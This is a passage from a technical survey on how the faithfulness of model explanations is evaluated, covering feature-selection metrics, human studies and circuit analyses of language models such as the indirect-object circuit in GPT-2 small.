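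*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third metric, infidelity, can disagree about which of two explanations of the same output is better. Infidelity measures how well the feature scores predict the change in output when the input changes. The paper argues that these disagreements often come from different views of what an explanation means, so the explanation's purpose should guide the choice of metric. For example, a lender's notice of why it refused a loan must meet legal requirements that don't apply to a debugging tool.

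With a two-class model, post-hoc accuracy and ACE can rank two equally long lists of features in opposite orders only when the tester averages over many inputs. On a single input, a list that keeps the label always gives it a higher probability than one that loses it. With three or more classes, the metrics can disagree this way even on a single input. For example, one list can keep the label with a probability of 0.40 because every other label has less, while another gives it 0.45 but loses it because a different label has 0.50.

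Some researchers score the metrics directly by their diagnosticity, which is how often a metric rates a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. Random ratings would score 50%. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends this to explanations that language models write. It edits the models so that the researchers know which explanation is faithful. For example, if a model uses the fact that Rihanna is a singer to answer that she is not a researcher, an explanation based on her album sales is unfaithful.

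Post-hoc accuracy would probably have low diagnosticity for single explanations. Suppose the faithful list always preserves the label of a two-class model and a random list preserves it half the time. The faithful list then scores higher on half of the inputs and ties on the rest. ACE can break many of those ties because it uses the model's probabilities.

### When an explanation says little about the model

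A correct explanation of one decision may still reveal almost nothing about how the model behaves elsewhere. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, make this precise for tabular data. They start with a class of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. Learning the model's output for an input x_0 rules out some of these functions, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if

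R(functions that fit the output and the explanation) < R(functions that fit the output)

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on n random inputs. For a linear model, the output and the gradient at one point determine the whole function, so the complexity falls to zero.

If the model could be any differentiable function with values between −1 and 1, its gradient at x_0 is not informative. One can change the slope of any such function in a tiny area around x_0 and leave the rest almost untouched. SHAP uses the model's output over a much wider range of inputs, but Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is not informative either if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can fit random labels in regions so small that they hardly affect the SHAP scores at x_0.

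The same reasoning applies to a single check of post-hoc accuracy. The check reveals the model's label for one more input, x_S, and a sufficiently flexible function could assign that label to x_S and behave in any way on other inputs.

These results depend on how little the user knows about the model. Gradients become informative if there are limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope changes, and SHAP becomes informative for trees of limited depth if n is large enough. The proofs also assume that the user sees the explanation for only one input, and most assume that the data have a probability density. A trained network is probably much smoother than the worst function in these classes, but a user can't use that without knowing how smooth it is.

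Günther and colleagues suggest that developers either disclose such limits or guarantee that the explanation changes only slowly within a stated distance of x_0. With that guarantee, a gradient is informative even if the user otherwise knows only a limit on the function's steepness.

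## Agreement with human judgement

For most trained models, nobody knows in advance which features the model uses, so researchers often test explanations on people. Some show people only the selected features and count how often they choose the same label as the model. Others ask people whether the selection looks sensible, or compare it with evidence that people marked beforehand. A few test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's output or notice its mistakes.

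### Reaching the model's label from the selected features

In the human version of post-hoc accuracy, a person sees only the selected features and makes the prediction in place of the model. Chen and colleagues gave crowd workers the ten words that L2X selected from each of 500 film reviews and asked whether the review was positive or negative. Selected words that were adjacent in the review stayed together on the screen, so a phrase like "not good at all" remained readable. Several workers judged each review, and the researchers averaged their answers. They ran the same test with the single sentence that L2X selected for the second network.

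| What L2X selected | Model repeats its own label | People give the model's label |
|---|---|---|
| Ten words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| One sentence | 84.9% | 77.4% |

Chen and colleagues point out that 84.4% is higher than the 83.3% for people who read the whole review, a figure they take from another paper. They conclude that the selected words can help people understand the model's behaviour. However, with 500 reviews the standard error of 84.4% is about 1.6 percentage points, so the two figures are practically the same.

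The treatment of unclear cases may also have raised the score. Workers labelled some lists "neutral" because they contained no opinion, or about as many positive words as negative ones. Chen and colleagues excluded these reviews when they calculated accuracy, and they do not report how many there were. If they excluded 50 of the 500 reviews, for example, 84.4% would mean 380 matches out of 450, or 76% of all 500. Excluding them would also favour an explainer that often selects words like "the" and "film", because its worst lists would not count.

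The study rests on the assumption that the selected words convey an attitude towards the film. Chen and colleagues argue that the results partly confirm this, since people and the model both usually reached the original label from the same ten words. But the two percentages do not show how often people and the model agreed with each other, which could be anywhere from 75% to 94% if both percentages applied to the same reviews. People and the model can also agree for different reasons. If the words include "captivating" and "twin", a person would call the review positive because of "captivating", while the model might do so because of "twin".

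A more basic problem is that the network is right about 90% of the time, so someone who had never run it could highlight the words that best express each reviewer's opinion, and people reading those words could match the network's label on about 90% of reviews. Results for the reviews that the network got wrong would be more informative, because a good explanation of those should lead people to the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues do not report these results separately.

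Liang and colleagues ran a similar test on nine explainers, so human scores can be compared with post-hoc accuracy. Twenty employees of the technology company Tencent judged 500 film reviews from ten words each. When the words were unclear, they had to guess, so no review was left out. Another 15 employees, all experts in machine learning, saw 25 pixels from each of 500 images of handwritten 3s and 8s and rated how likely each digit was. The two explainers new to this report are VIBI, a version of L2X with a constraint that encourages brief explanations, and CXPlain, which also uses the true labels. All figures are percentages.

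| Explainer | Reviews, model | Reviews, people | Digits, model | Digits, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' own | 98.48 | 92.98 | 99.04 | 94.46 |
| VIBI | 90.79 | 84.33 | 98.29 | 92.17 |
| CXPlain | 90.60 | 84.97 | 99.40 | 94.57 |
| LIME | 89.75 | 83.98 | 80.37 | 70.29 |
| L2X | 89.23 | 83.49 | 91.38 | 86.58 |
| Gradients times input | 87.31 | 78.23 | 99.45 | 94.58 |
| Gradients | 85.58 | 73.58 | 98.19 | 94.37 |
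| SHAP | 50.17 | 53.22 | 92.74 | 87.75 |
| INFD | 40.50 | 46.27 | 89.62 | 84.33 |

The explainers rank almost identically with people and with the model. On each task, only one neighbouring pair changes places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.98. This is good evidence that, on these tasks, a selection with high post-hoc accuracy also contains information people can use.

Agreement with human judgement is weaker evidence that the explainers found what the networks relied on. Both networks are accurate and learned from labels that reflect human judgement, so words that help people judge a review's tone will usually help the network too. The two rankings would be more likely to differ if a network used something that people overlook. For example, on pictures of pullovers and shirts, Liang and colleagues' explainer kept selecting much the same regions and had a post-hoc accuracy of 97.80%,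 while VIBI mostly traced outlines and scored 84.10%. People might well have done better with the outlines, but the paper reports no human test on those pictures.

The highest human score on the reviews is also higher than a good reader should get. The network is right on 88.60% of test reviews, so a person who identified every reviewer's true opinion would match its label equally often. With the words from Liang and colleagues' explainer, people matched it 92.98% of the time. If the 500 reviews were typical, those words led people to the network's mistaken label on at least 4% of them. The explainer may have found the words that misled the network. But it also receives the network's label as an input, so it may have just picked words that point to that label, and people's answers would be the same either way.

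### Whether the selection looks sensible

Jethani and colleagues asked two radiologists to compare the regions that four explainers had selected in 50 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, the radiologists saw the four selections in random order, judged which gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart, and ranked them, with ties allowed. REAL-X had the best average rank at 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57.

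L2X came last even though its own predictor, using the same regions, classified 75.0% of the X-rays correctly. The radiologists had no chance to learn what L2X's choice of regions meant, so L2X's low ranking fits the other evidence that it encodes the label.

REAL-X also did best with EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random selections. EVAL-X's accuracies put the other three explainers in the opposite order to the radiologists' ranking, with 54.0% for L2X, 52.3% for INVASE and 51.7% for BASE-X. This reversal probably means little, because all three accuracies are close to chance and, with 300 test images, each has a standard error of about 3 points. By area under the ROC curve, BASE-X is slightly ahead of L2X, at 0.595 against 0.581. The radiologists did see clear differences among these three explainers, so either they noticed something that EVAL-X did not detect or they were judging something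 else.

Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its width with the chest's and checking its outline, so a radiologist will look for regions along those edges. The radiologist's judgement is a fair standard in this experiment because the explainers learned from the diagnoses and there was no separate model to explain, but it would be a poor one for a classifier that had learned to recognise, say, a marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays. The explainers could also select different numbers of regions, and a radiologist judging whether a selection is sufficient will tend to favour a larger one.

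People without expert knowledge may prefer a less informative explanation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of a questionnaire about recognising bullmastiffs. Someone who knows little about dogs may rate a map that highlights features all dogs share higher than one that highlights what distinguishes a bullmastiff from other breeds.

Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so benchmarks such as ERASER measure how much an explainer's selection overlaps with the passages people marked. The usual score, F1, is high only if the selection contains most of the marked text and little else.

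*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from HotpotQA, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles in which a system has to answer each question and list the sentences that support its answer. One question asks for the area of the desert around the town of Ghanzi. People had marked two sentences as evidence, one that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and one that gives the desert's area. The system answered correctly but listed only one of the marked sentences, along with an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi. Half of its list matches the marked evidence, and it found half of that evidence, so its F1 is 0.5. However, if the system did use the irrelevant sentence, it was correct to list it, and a list with a perfect F1 would have misreported what the system used.

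*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) argues that using human explanations as ground truth is a mistake in reasoning. Its example is a review containing the words "used to be my favorite". Researchers had argued that one explainer was better than others because it alone scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, as a person would. But a model can make its prediction without using the words "used to be", and then an explanation that gives them a negative score is wrong.

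Overlap with marked evidence does not reliably predict what people think of an explanation. Schuff and colleagues asked 75 crowd workers to judge 15 question-answering systems. Ten were entries on the HotpotQA leaderboard, and the researchers built the other five from correct or random answers and sentences. Each worker saw 25 answers from one system, with the supporting sentences, and rated qualities such as whether the explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the human ratings were below 0.5.

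The correlation between the leaderboard's main score and the ratings also fell over time, from moderately positive to slightly negative for some ratings. Schuff and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. With only ten real systems, spread over several years, the trend could also be due to chance. They add that ERASER's creators did not ask people to rate the explanations, so its results don't show how users would perceive a high-scoring explanation.

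### Predicting and correcting the model

An explanation that people find convincing may not help them use the model. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether explanations helped 320 lay people judge an image network's labels. Each person saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that gives the network the most confidence in its label. Others saw a map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the network, or three similar photographs from the training data.

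| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On the everyday photographs, the differences between the three kinds of map were not statistically significant, so people did about as well with a map unrelated to the network. On the dogs, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no map. The network was wrong on two thirds of the test images, a third of which the researchers had altered to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on the dogs.

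Heat maps were more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues considered only unaltered photographs and weighted them by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday objects, an automatic rule that accepted labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and people who also had a heat map were right up to 88.77% of the time. The maps probably helped because most people can recognise everyday objects themselves. A map often highlights the main object whether or not the network has named it correctly, so it is less useful to someone who can't tell two breeds apart.

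Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether automatic scores could predict which heat maps helped users. For 150 correctly labelled photographs in each collection, they measured how well the maps from Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation overlapped with boxes that people had drawn around the object. The highest correlation between these scores and users' accuracy was 0.22, and most were close to zero. This shows that a map can overlap well with the boxes people draw without helping users. The scores don't measure the effect of removing features, so the result doesn't count against post-hoc accuracy or ACE.

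*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) examines a metric closer to these two, the deletion score. In its experiments, 1,150 people studied a model's outputs together with heat maps and then predicted its output on new images. Explainers with better deletion scores did not clearly help people more, and on some images they may have helped less.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the heat maps in these comparisons differ in appearance and complexity as well as correctness, so a difference in people's performance may have nothing to do with correctness. People may also solve image tasks by recognising what is in the picture.

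Baer and colleagues avoided both problems by using artificial data. They showed 200 people wavy curves, each with a highlighted region, and asked them to predict which of two classes an AI would assign. The class depended on whether one particular stretch of the curve, 30 points out of 200, contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the curve had similar bumps that did not affect the class, so nobody could find the right stretch without the highlighting. The researchers used no real AI, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. In three of the four groups, they shifted the highlighting so that it only partly covered the correct stretch. Everyone practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

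| Overlap with the correct stretch | Predictions that were right | People who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse with explanations that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones. The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to interpret, and there was no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%, perhaps because people at 70% were already close to guessing. A small gain on a faithfulness metric may therefore not help users, although Baer and colleagues measured correctness by overlap rather than by running a model on partial inputs.

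Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the classes correctly, and many of the others did little better than chance. Of those 23, only 12 could describe the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. If the researchers had judged the explanations by users' performance alone, they might have concluded that correct highlighting was unfaithful.

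Asking people whether they understood would have been even more misleading. In the group with 70% overlap, 40% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37% in the group with 55% overlap and 59% in the group with full overlap. Across all groups, no rating correlated above 0.24 with how well people predicted.

Other recent studies have found that different kinds of evaluation disagree. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three explainers by users' ratings, users' performance and automatic metrics. According to Baer and colleagues, the three kinds of evaluation disagreed on which explainer was best. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examines explanations that describe how an input would have to change to get a different output. Automatic metrics matched people's ratings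 only weakly, and combining metrics did not reliably improve the match.

### Average causal effect has no human counterpart yet

There seems to be no published human study of ACE. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show some people the ten selected words of a review and others ten random words from the same review, then subtract the second group's rate of agreement with the model from the first group's.

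Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues report how often people match the model's label when shown random words, so it is hard to say how good 84.4% is. If that rate were 65%, for example, L2X's selection would improve on random words by about 19 percentage points, compared with the 34 points by which it improves on random guessing.

The closest available evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues' results for Extremal Perturbation. This method searches for the selection that makes the network most confident in its label, so it would probably have a high ACE. However, the heat maps in the study combined selections of four sizes, and nobody calculated ACE for them. People who used these maps did no better than others on everyday photographs and worse on dogs. This suggests that a high ACE would not guarantee that an explanation helps people spot a model's errors. Someone looking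 for errors also needs to see the evidence against the label, and the selection shows only the evidence for it.

### Should people be the standard?

The best argument for testing explanations on people is that they don't share the weaknesses of the networks that usually do the scoring. Covering parts of an image with black squares can make a network classify it as a crossword puzzle, but a person understands that part of the picture is missing. A person who hasn't practised with an explainer also can't decode a label from the position of a pixel, so if such people can tell the model's label from ten words, the words themselves must contain evidence for it. Baer and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which deliberately incorrect explanations made people worse at tasks such as identifying birds.

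The argument fails when a model relies on something people would not use. Suppose half the photographs in a set show wolves and half show huskies, every wolf photograph has a watermark in one corner, and the model uses only the watermark. One explainer selects the corner and another selects the animal's face. When an explainer doesn't select the corner, the filler leaves that corner without a watermark.

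| Selected patch | Model repeats its own label | People give the model's label |
|---|---|---|
| The corner | 100% | about 50% |
| The animal's face | 50% | nearly 100% |

Both post-hoc accuracy and ACE would favour the corner, which is the correct explanation. People would favour the face, and their labels would almost always match the model's, but for a reason unrelated to the model. Liang and colleagues, who used human scores themselves, accept that people may not understand or like the features a model uses, because "we are explaining the given model, not human".

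Schuff and colleagues make the same point by imagining that someone replaces the model but keeps the explanation. The explanation looks as plausible as before, but it may not be true of the new model. Any score that depends only on the explanation and the person judging it will stay the same. Zhang and colleagues use the term confirmation bias for the mistake of concluding that the network used the object because the explanation highlights it. They still consider human inspection useful for debugging, which seems right, since an odd explanation is often the first sign that a model relies on a watermark or on snow in the background.

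A fairer test of odd explanations is to ask people to predict the model's output after some practice. In the watermark example, a person who sees the highlighted corner and the model's label for a few photographs can learn that the model labels a photograph "wolf" when it has the mark. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* includes a similar case, a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background.

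But practice also lets people learn a code, as L2X's predictor did with single pixels. They could then predict the labels well from an explanation that reveals almost nothing about the features the model uses. Baer and colleagues ruled this out by placing the decisive stretch of each curve at random, regardless of class, so the position of the highlighting didn't indicate the class. This is harder to do in studies of trained models, because where an explainer finds evidence often depends on the label.

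## The same measurements on parts inside a language model

An explanation can also name parts of the model itself. While a language model runs, researchers can record the output of any component and overwrite it with something else. Explanations usually name attention heads, which move information from one word position to another, or neurons, which are single numbers within a layer. Others name features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a particular behaviour.

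Keeping the circuit and overwriting everything else corresponds to sufficiency, or to post-hoc accuracy if the tester checks only the top answer. Overwriting the circuit and recording the shift in output gives the circuit's causal effect. Circuits can also be compared with a random reference, as in ACE. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all of its random sets.

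### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The most studied case is *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. GPT-2 small is an early language model with 144 attention heads. When a sentence says that Mary and John went to a shop and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model can supply the indirect object, Mary. They measured the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

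They worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with the contribution it made when the same sentence contained three unrelated names, and recorded how far the lead fell. The lead fell most for three heads. These heads mostly drew on the position of the right name and copied whatever name they drew on, so the researchers called them Name Movers. They then used the same procedure to find four heads that steer the Name Movers away from John, and earlier heads that detect that John appears twice.

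Wang and colleagues next removed all three Name Movers at once to check whether they had missed anything. The lead fell by only 5%, because other heads now performed the same function, including one that had previously pushed the output towards the wrong name. The researchers added eight of these Backup Name Movers to the circuit, bringing it to 26 heads.

To test the circuit, they kept the circuit's 26 heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average over sentences containing three different names. The resulting lead was within 0.46 of the whole model's, or 87% of it. They call this criterion faithfulness, using the word more narrowly than usual. They left the layers between the attention layers untouched, and the model can't do the task if all of these after the first are removed, so the 26 heads do not achieve the 87% by themselves.

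Like other tests that only keep the selected parts, this one can't detect a missing duplicate. If a model contains two identical circuits, A and B, and either one gives a lead of 3, an explanation that names only A is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires that for every subset K of the circuit C,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

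is small, where F is the average lead and M is the whole model. If K is all of A, nothing remains of the explanation and its lead is 0, but the model still has B and a lead of 3. The difference of 3 exposes the omission.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tried only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search for the worst subset found a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the model's lead, so the circuit fails the strict criterion. They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that favour the wrong name. Its lead was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. Only the completeness test showed that the smaller circuit left out more than the full one.

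### How backup heads hide a causal effect

Overwriting a head changes the input to every later head, whereas blanking a word in a review leaves the other words unchanged. The later heads may compensate, so a small effect on the output doesn't show that the model wasn't using the overwritten head.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a puzzle about two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If Suzy hadn't thrown, the bottle would still have broken, even though her rock is the one that broke it. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle intact.

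They apply the same idea to GPT-2. They overwrite some attention heads, hold some later heads at their original values, and average the results over many choices of which later heads to hold. The table gives the average fall in the lead.

| Heads overwritten | Later heads free to react | Some later heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup Name Movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

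When the later heads can react, the backups look about five times as important as the Name Movers they back up. Holding some of the later heads fixed reverses the order. Someone who wants to disable the behaviour needs the first column, because it predicts what happens when the Name Movers are gone. The second column is closer to what the Name Movers contribute in the intact model, so it suits an explanation better.

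### What to put in place of an internal part

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, train a model on masked text, which gives it a learned blank for missing words. An attention head has no comparable blank, and researchers use several substitutes:

- Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Later parts may rely on its usual level of activity, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
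- Mean ablation uses the part's average output over a collection of texts.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another text.
- Activation patching also copies in activity from another run, usually on a matched text that differs only in the detail under study, such as the names.

The last three remove what varies between the texts and keep what is constant. If every text calls for a name at the end, the information that a name should come next remains. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) concludes that the replacement partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether a circuit can produce a name and whether it can select the right one, while mean ablation tests only the selection.

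Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the 26-head circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described as a set of connections but tested by overwriting whole heads. When Miller and colleagues overwrote individual connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the whole model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Overwriting heads at every word position also gave lower scores than overwriting them only at positions outside the circuit.

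The score even depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's leads on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. On the real sentences, Miller and colleagues found scores as extreme as tens of thousands of per cent, probably where the model's own lead was close to zero. An average of 87% is therefore a poor guide to the score on any one sentence.

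A replacement can also supply a wrong answer. Another circuit recalls which of three sports a famous player plays, so guessing is right 33% of the time. Overwriting the whole model's activity with averages gave about 33% accuracy. Overwriting it with activity from a player of a different sport gave 0%, and the circuit also scored 0% with this replacement.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call this second kind of damage "spoofing" and the loss of the part's own information "deletion". To reduce spoofing, they replace a part's output with a constant trained for that part to disturb the model's output as little as possible. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average, because the average damage over several constants can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

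The table shows the damage measured with the optimal constant as a fraction of the damage measured by each other method, for the median part of GPT-2 on the indirect-object task.

| Method | Damage that remains with the optimal constant |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 11.1% |
| Resample ablation | 17.7% |
| Mean ablation | 33.0% |
| Patching from a sentence with other names | 88.9% |

By this measure, zero ablation exaggerates a typical part's importance about ninefold. The choice of ablation method also affects how good the 2022 circuit looks. With the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits that disturbed the output 84% to 85% less. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% better, so the hand-built one looks nearly as good as possible. But the constants are trained to help the rest of the model do the task, so a good score may be partly due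 to them rather than the circuit.

### A benchmark for circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that explain the inside of language models, fixed the tasks, the matched texts and the scoring so that results would be comparable. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the lead of the right answer, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every part patched. They calculate f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best.

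A circuit scores well on CPR if its parts help the right answer, and well on CMD if it behaves like the model, including its mistakes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports updated results in which one method has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the indirect-object task with Gemma-2. A single series of circuits can't have both scores, because a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20, so the method must have chosen different circuits for each score.

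The next table gives CMD on the indirect-object task for two models. The last column is for a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It shows how often a method ranks a true connection above a false one, with chance at 0.5. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
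|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, matched texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| The same with matched texts and several gradient steps | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

A method scores about 0.75 if its circuits recover nothing even when they include half of the model's connections. Random circuits perform this poorly on GPT-2, so beating them is much easier than beating a baseline of ten random words from a film review.

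Patching connections one at a time measures each one's effect exactly, but the method did poorly on Qwen-2.5 and worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that either they used too few examples, because the method is slow, or individual effects don't predict what happens when many connections change together. Backup heads are one reason to expect the second problem.

Attribution patching had a better CMD with matched texts than with averages on every task and model, but it was slightly worse at finding the known circuit. The benchmark patches from matched texts when it calculates CMD, which favours methods that do the same.

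Three teams entered circuit methods in the 2025 shared task. Combining scores from several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. One entry that discarded these connections had a CMD of 0.01 for Llama-3.1 on indirect objects but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions, so a method that works on the standard example may fail on other tasks.

Neither CPR nor CMD measures what happens when the circuit is removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures that do: kill, which is the loss of performance after patching the circuit, and net, which is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. Net has no counterpart for words in a review. It is useful here because a head may serve many tasks, and removing one that the model needs for all language would have a large effect on any of them. On GPT-2, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, their method, which scores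 heads in groups, did better on both measures than gradient-based methods.

Keeping only some parts of a model and removing those same parts can give conflicting results, just as with input features. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compares sets of heads in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On several languages, one set preserved accuracy best when the researchers set all other heads to zero, but removing it did much less harm than removing the heads in the circuit. Redundancy could explain this, or the heads set to zero may have been interfering with the task.

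### Neurons and learned features

Mueller and colleagues also test claims about what a part represents. Suppose someone claims that a set of features stores whether to carry a one when adding two numbers. The tester runs the model on 17 + 25 but overwrites those features with their values from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the claim is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

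On Llama-3.1, such swaps gave the predicted answer 38% of the time with sparse-autoencoder features, 47% with the plain numbers in the model's layers, which those features are meant to improve on, and 54% with directions trained for the purpose. The researchers see only faint signs of a carry variable in the model, which may not use one. Swapping the answer in multiple-choice science questions worked better, at 74%, 85% and 88% respectively.

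Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reach a similar conclusion by keeping and removing parts of a model. The model's task is to choose between verbs such as "is" and "are" to match a subject. They measure faithfulness with the same ratio as Mueller and colleagues, and define completeness as that ratio after the circuit is removed. A perfect circuit therefore scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. This test is simpler than the 2022 version of completeness, which compares the circuit with the model under many removals.

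About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored almost perfectly on both metrics. Earlier comparisons made neurons look far less efficient because they used each layer's output after its final mixing step. Using the values before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The result comes from four sets of template sentences with 40 test pairs each, so it may not hold for less regular behaviour.

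A sparse autoencoder also reproduces a layer's activity imperfectly. Arora and colleagues follow the usual practice of including the leftover error as part of a circuit, so a circuit of supposedly interpretable features can depend on something nobody has interpreted. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tests connections between such features by deleting them from a linear approximation of the model. The model itself might respond differently.

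### Parts that nobody can judge by eye

Unlike the word "superb", an attention head or a neuron has no obvious meaning, so researchers study when it is active and then name it. The name can make an explanation sound more convincing than the evidence allows. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. When they inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features became active, depending on the model, layer and data. Many of these features may respond to words that often accompany reasoning.

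Patching can show that such a feature affects the output without showing that its name is right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes a related distinction between an explanation that gives the same outputs as the model and one that also matches its internal steps. A circuit score such as 87% is about the outputs, so evidence about the steps has to come from tests like the carry swap, or from experiments on individual heads like those that identified the Name Movers.
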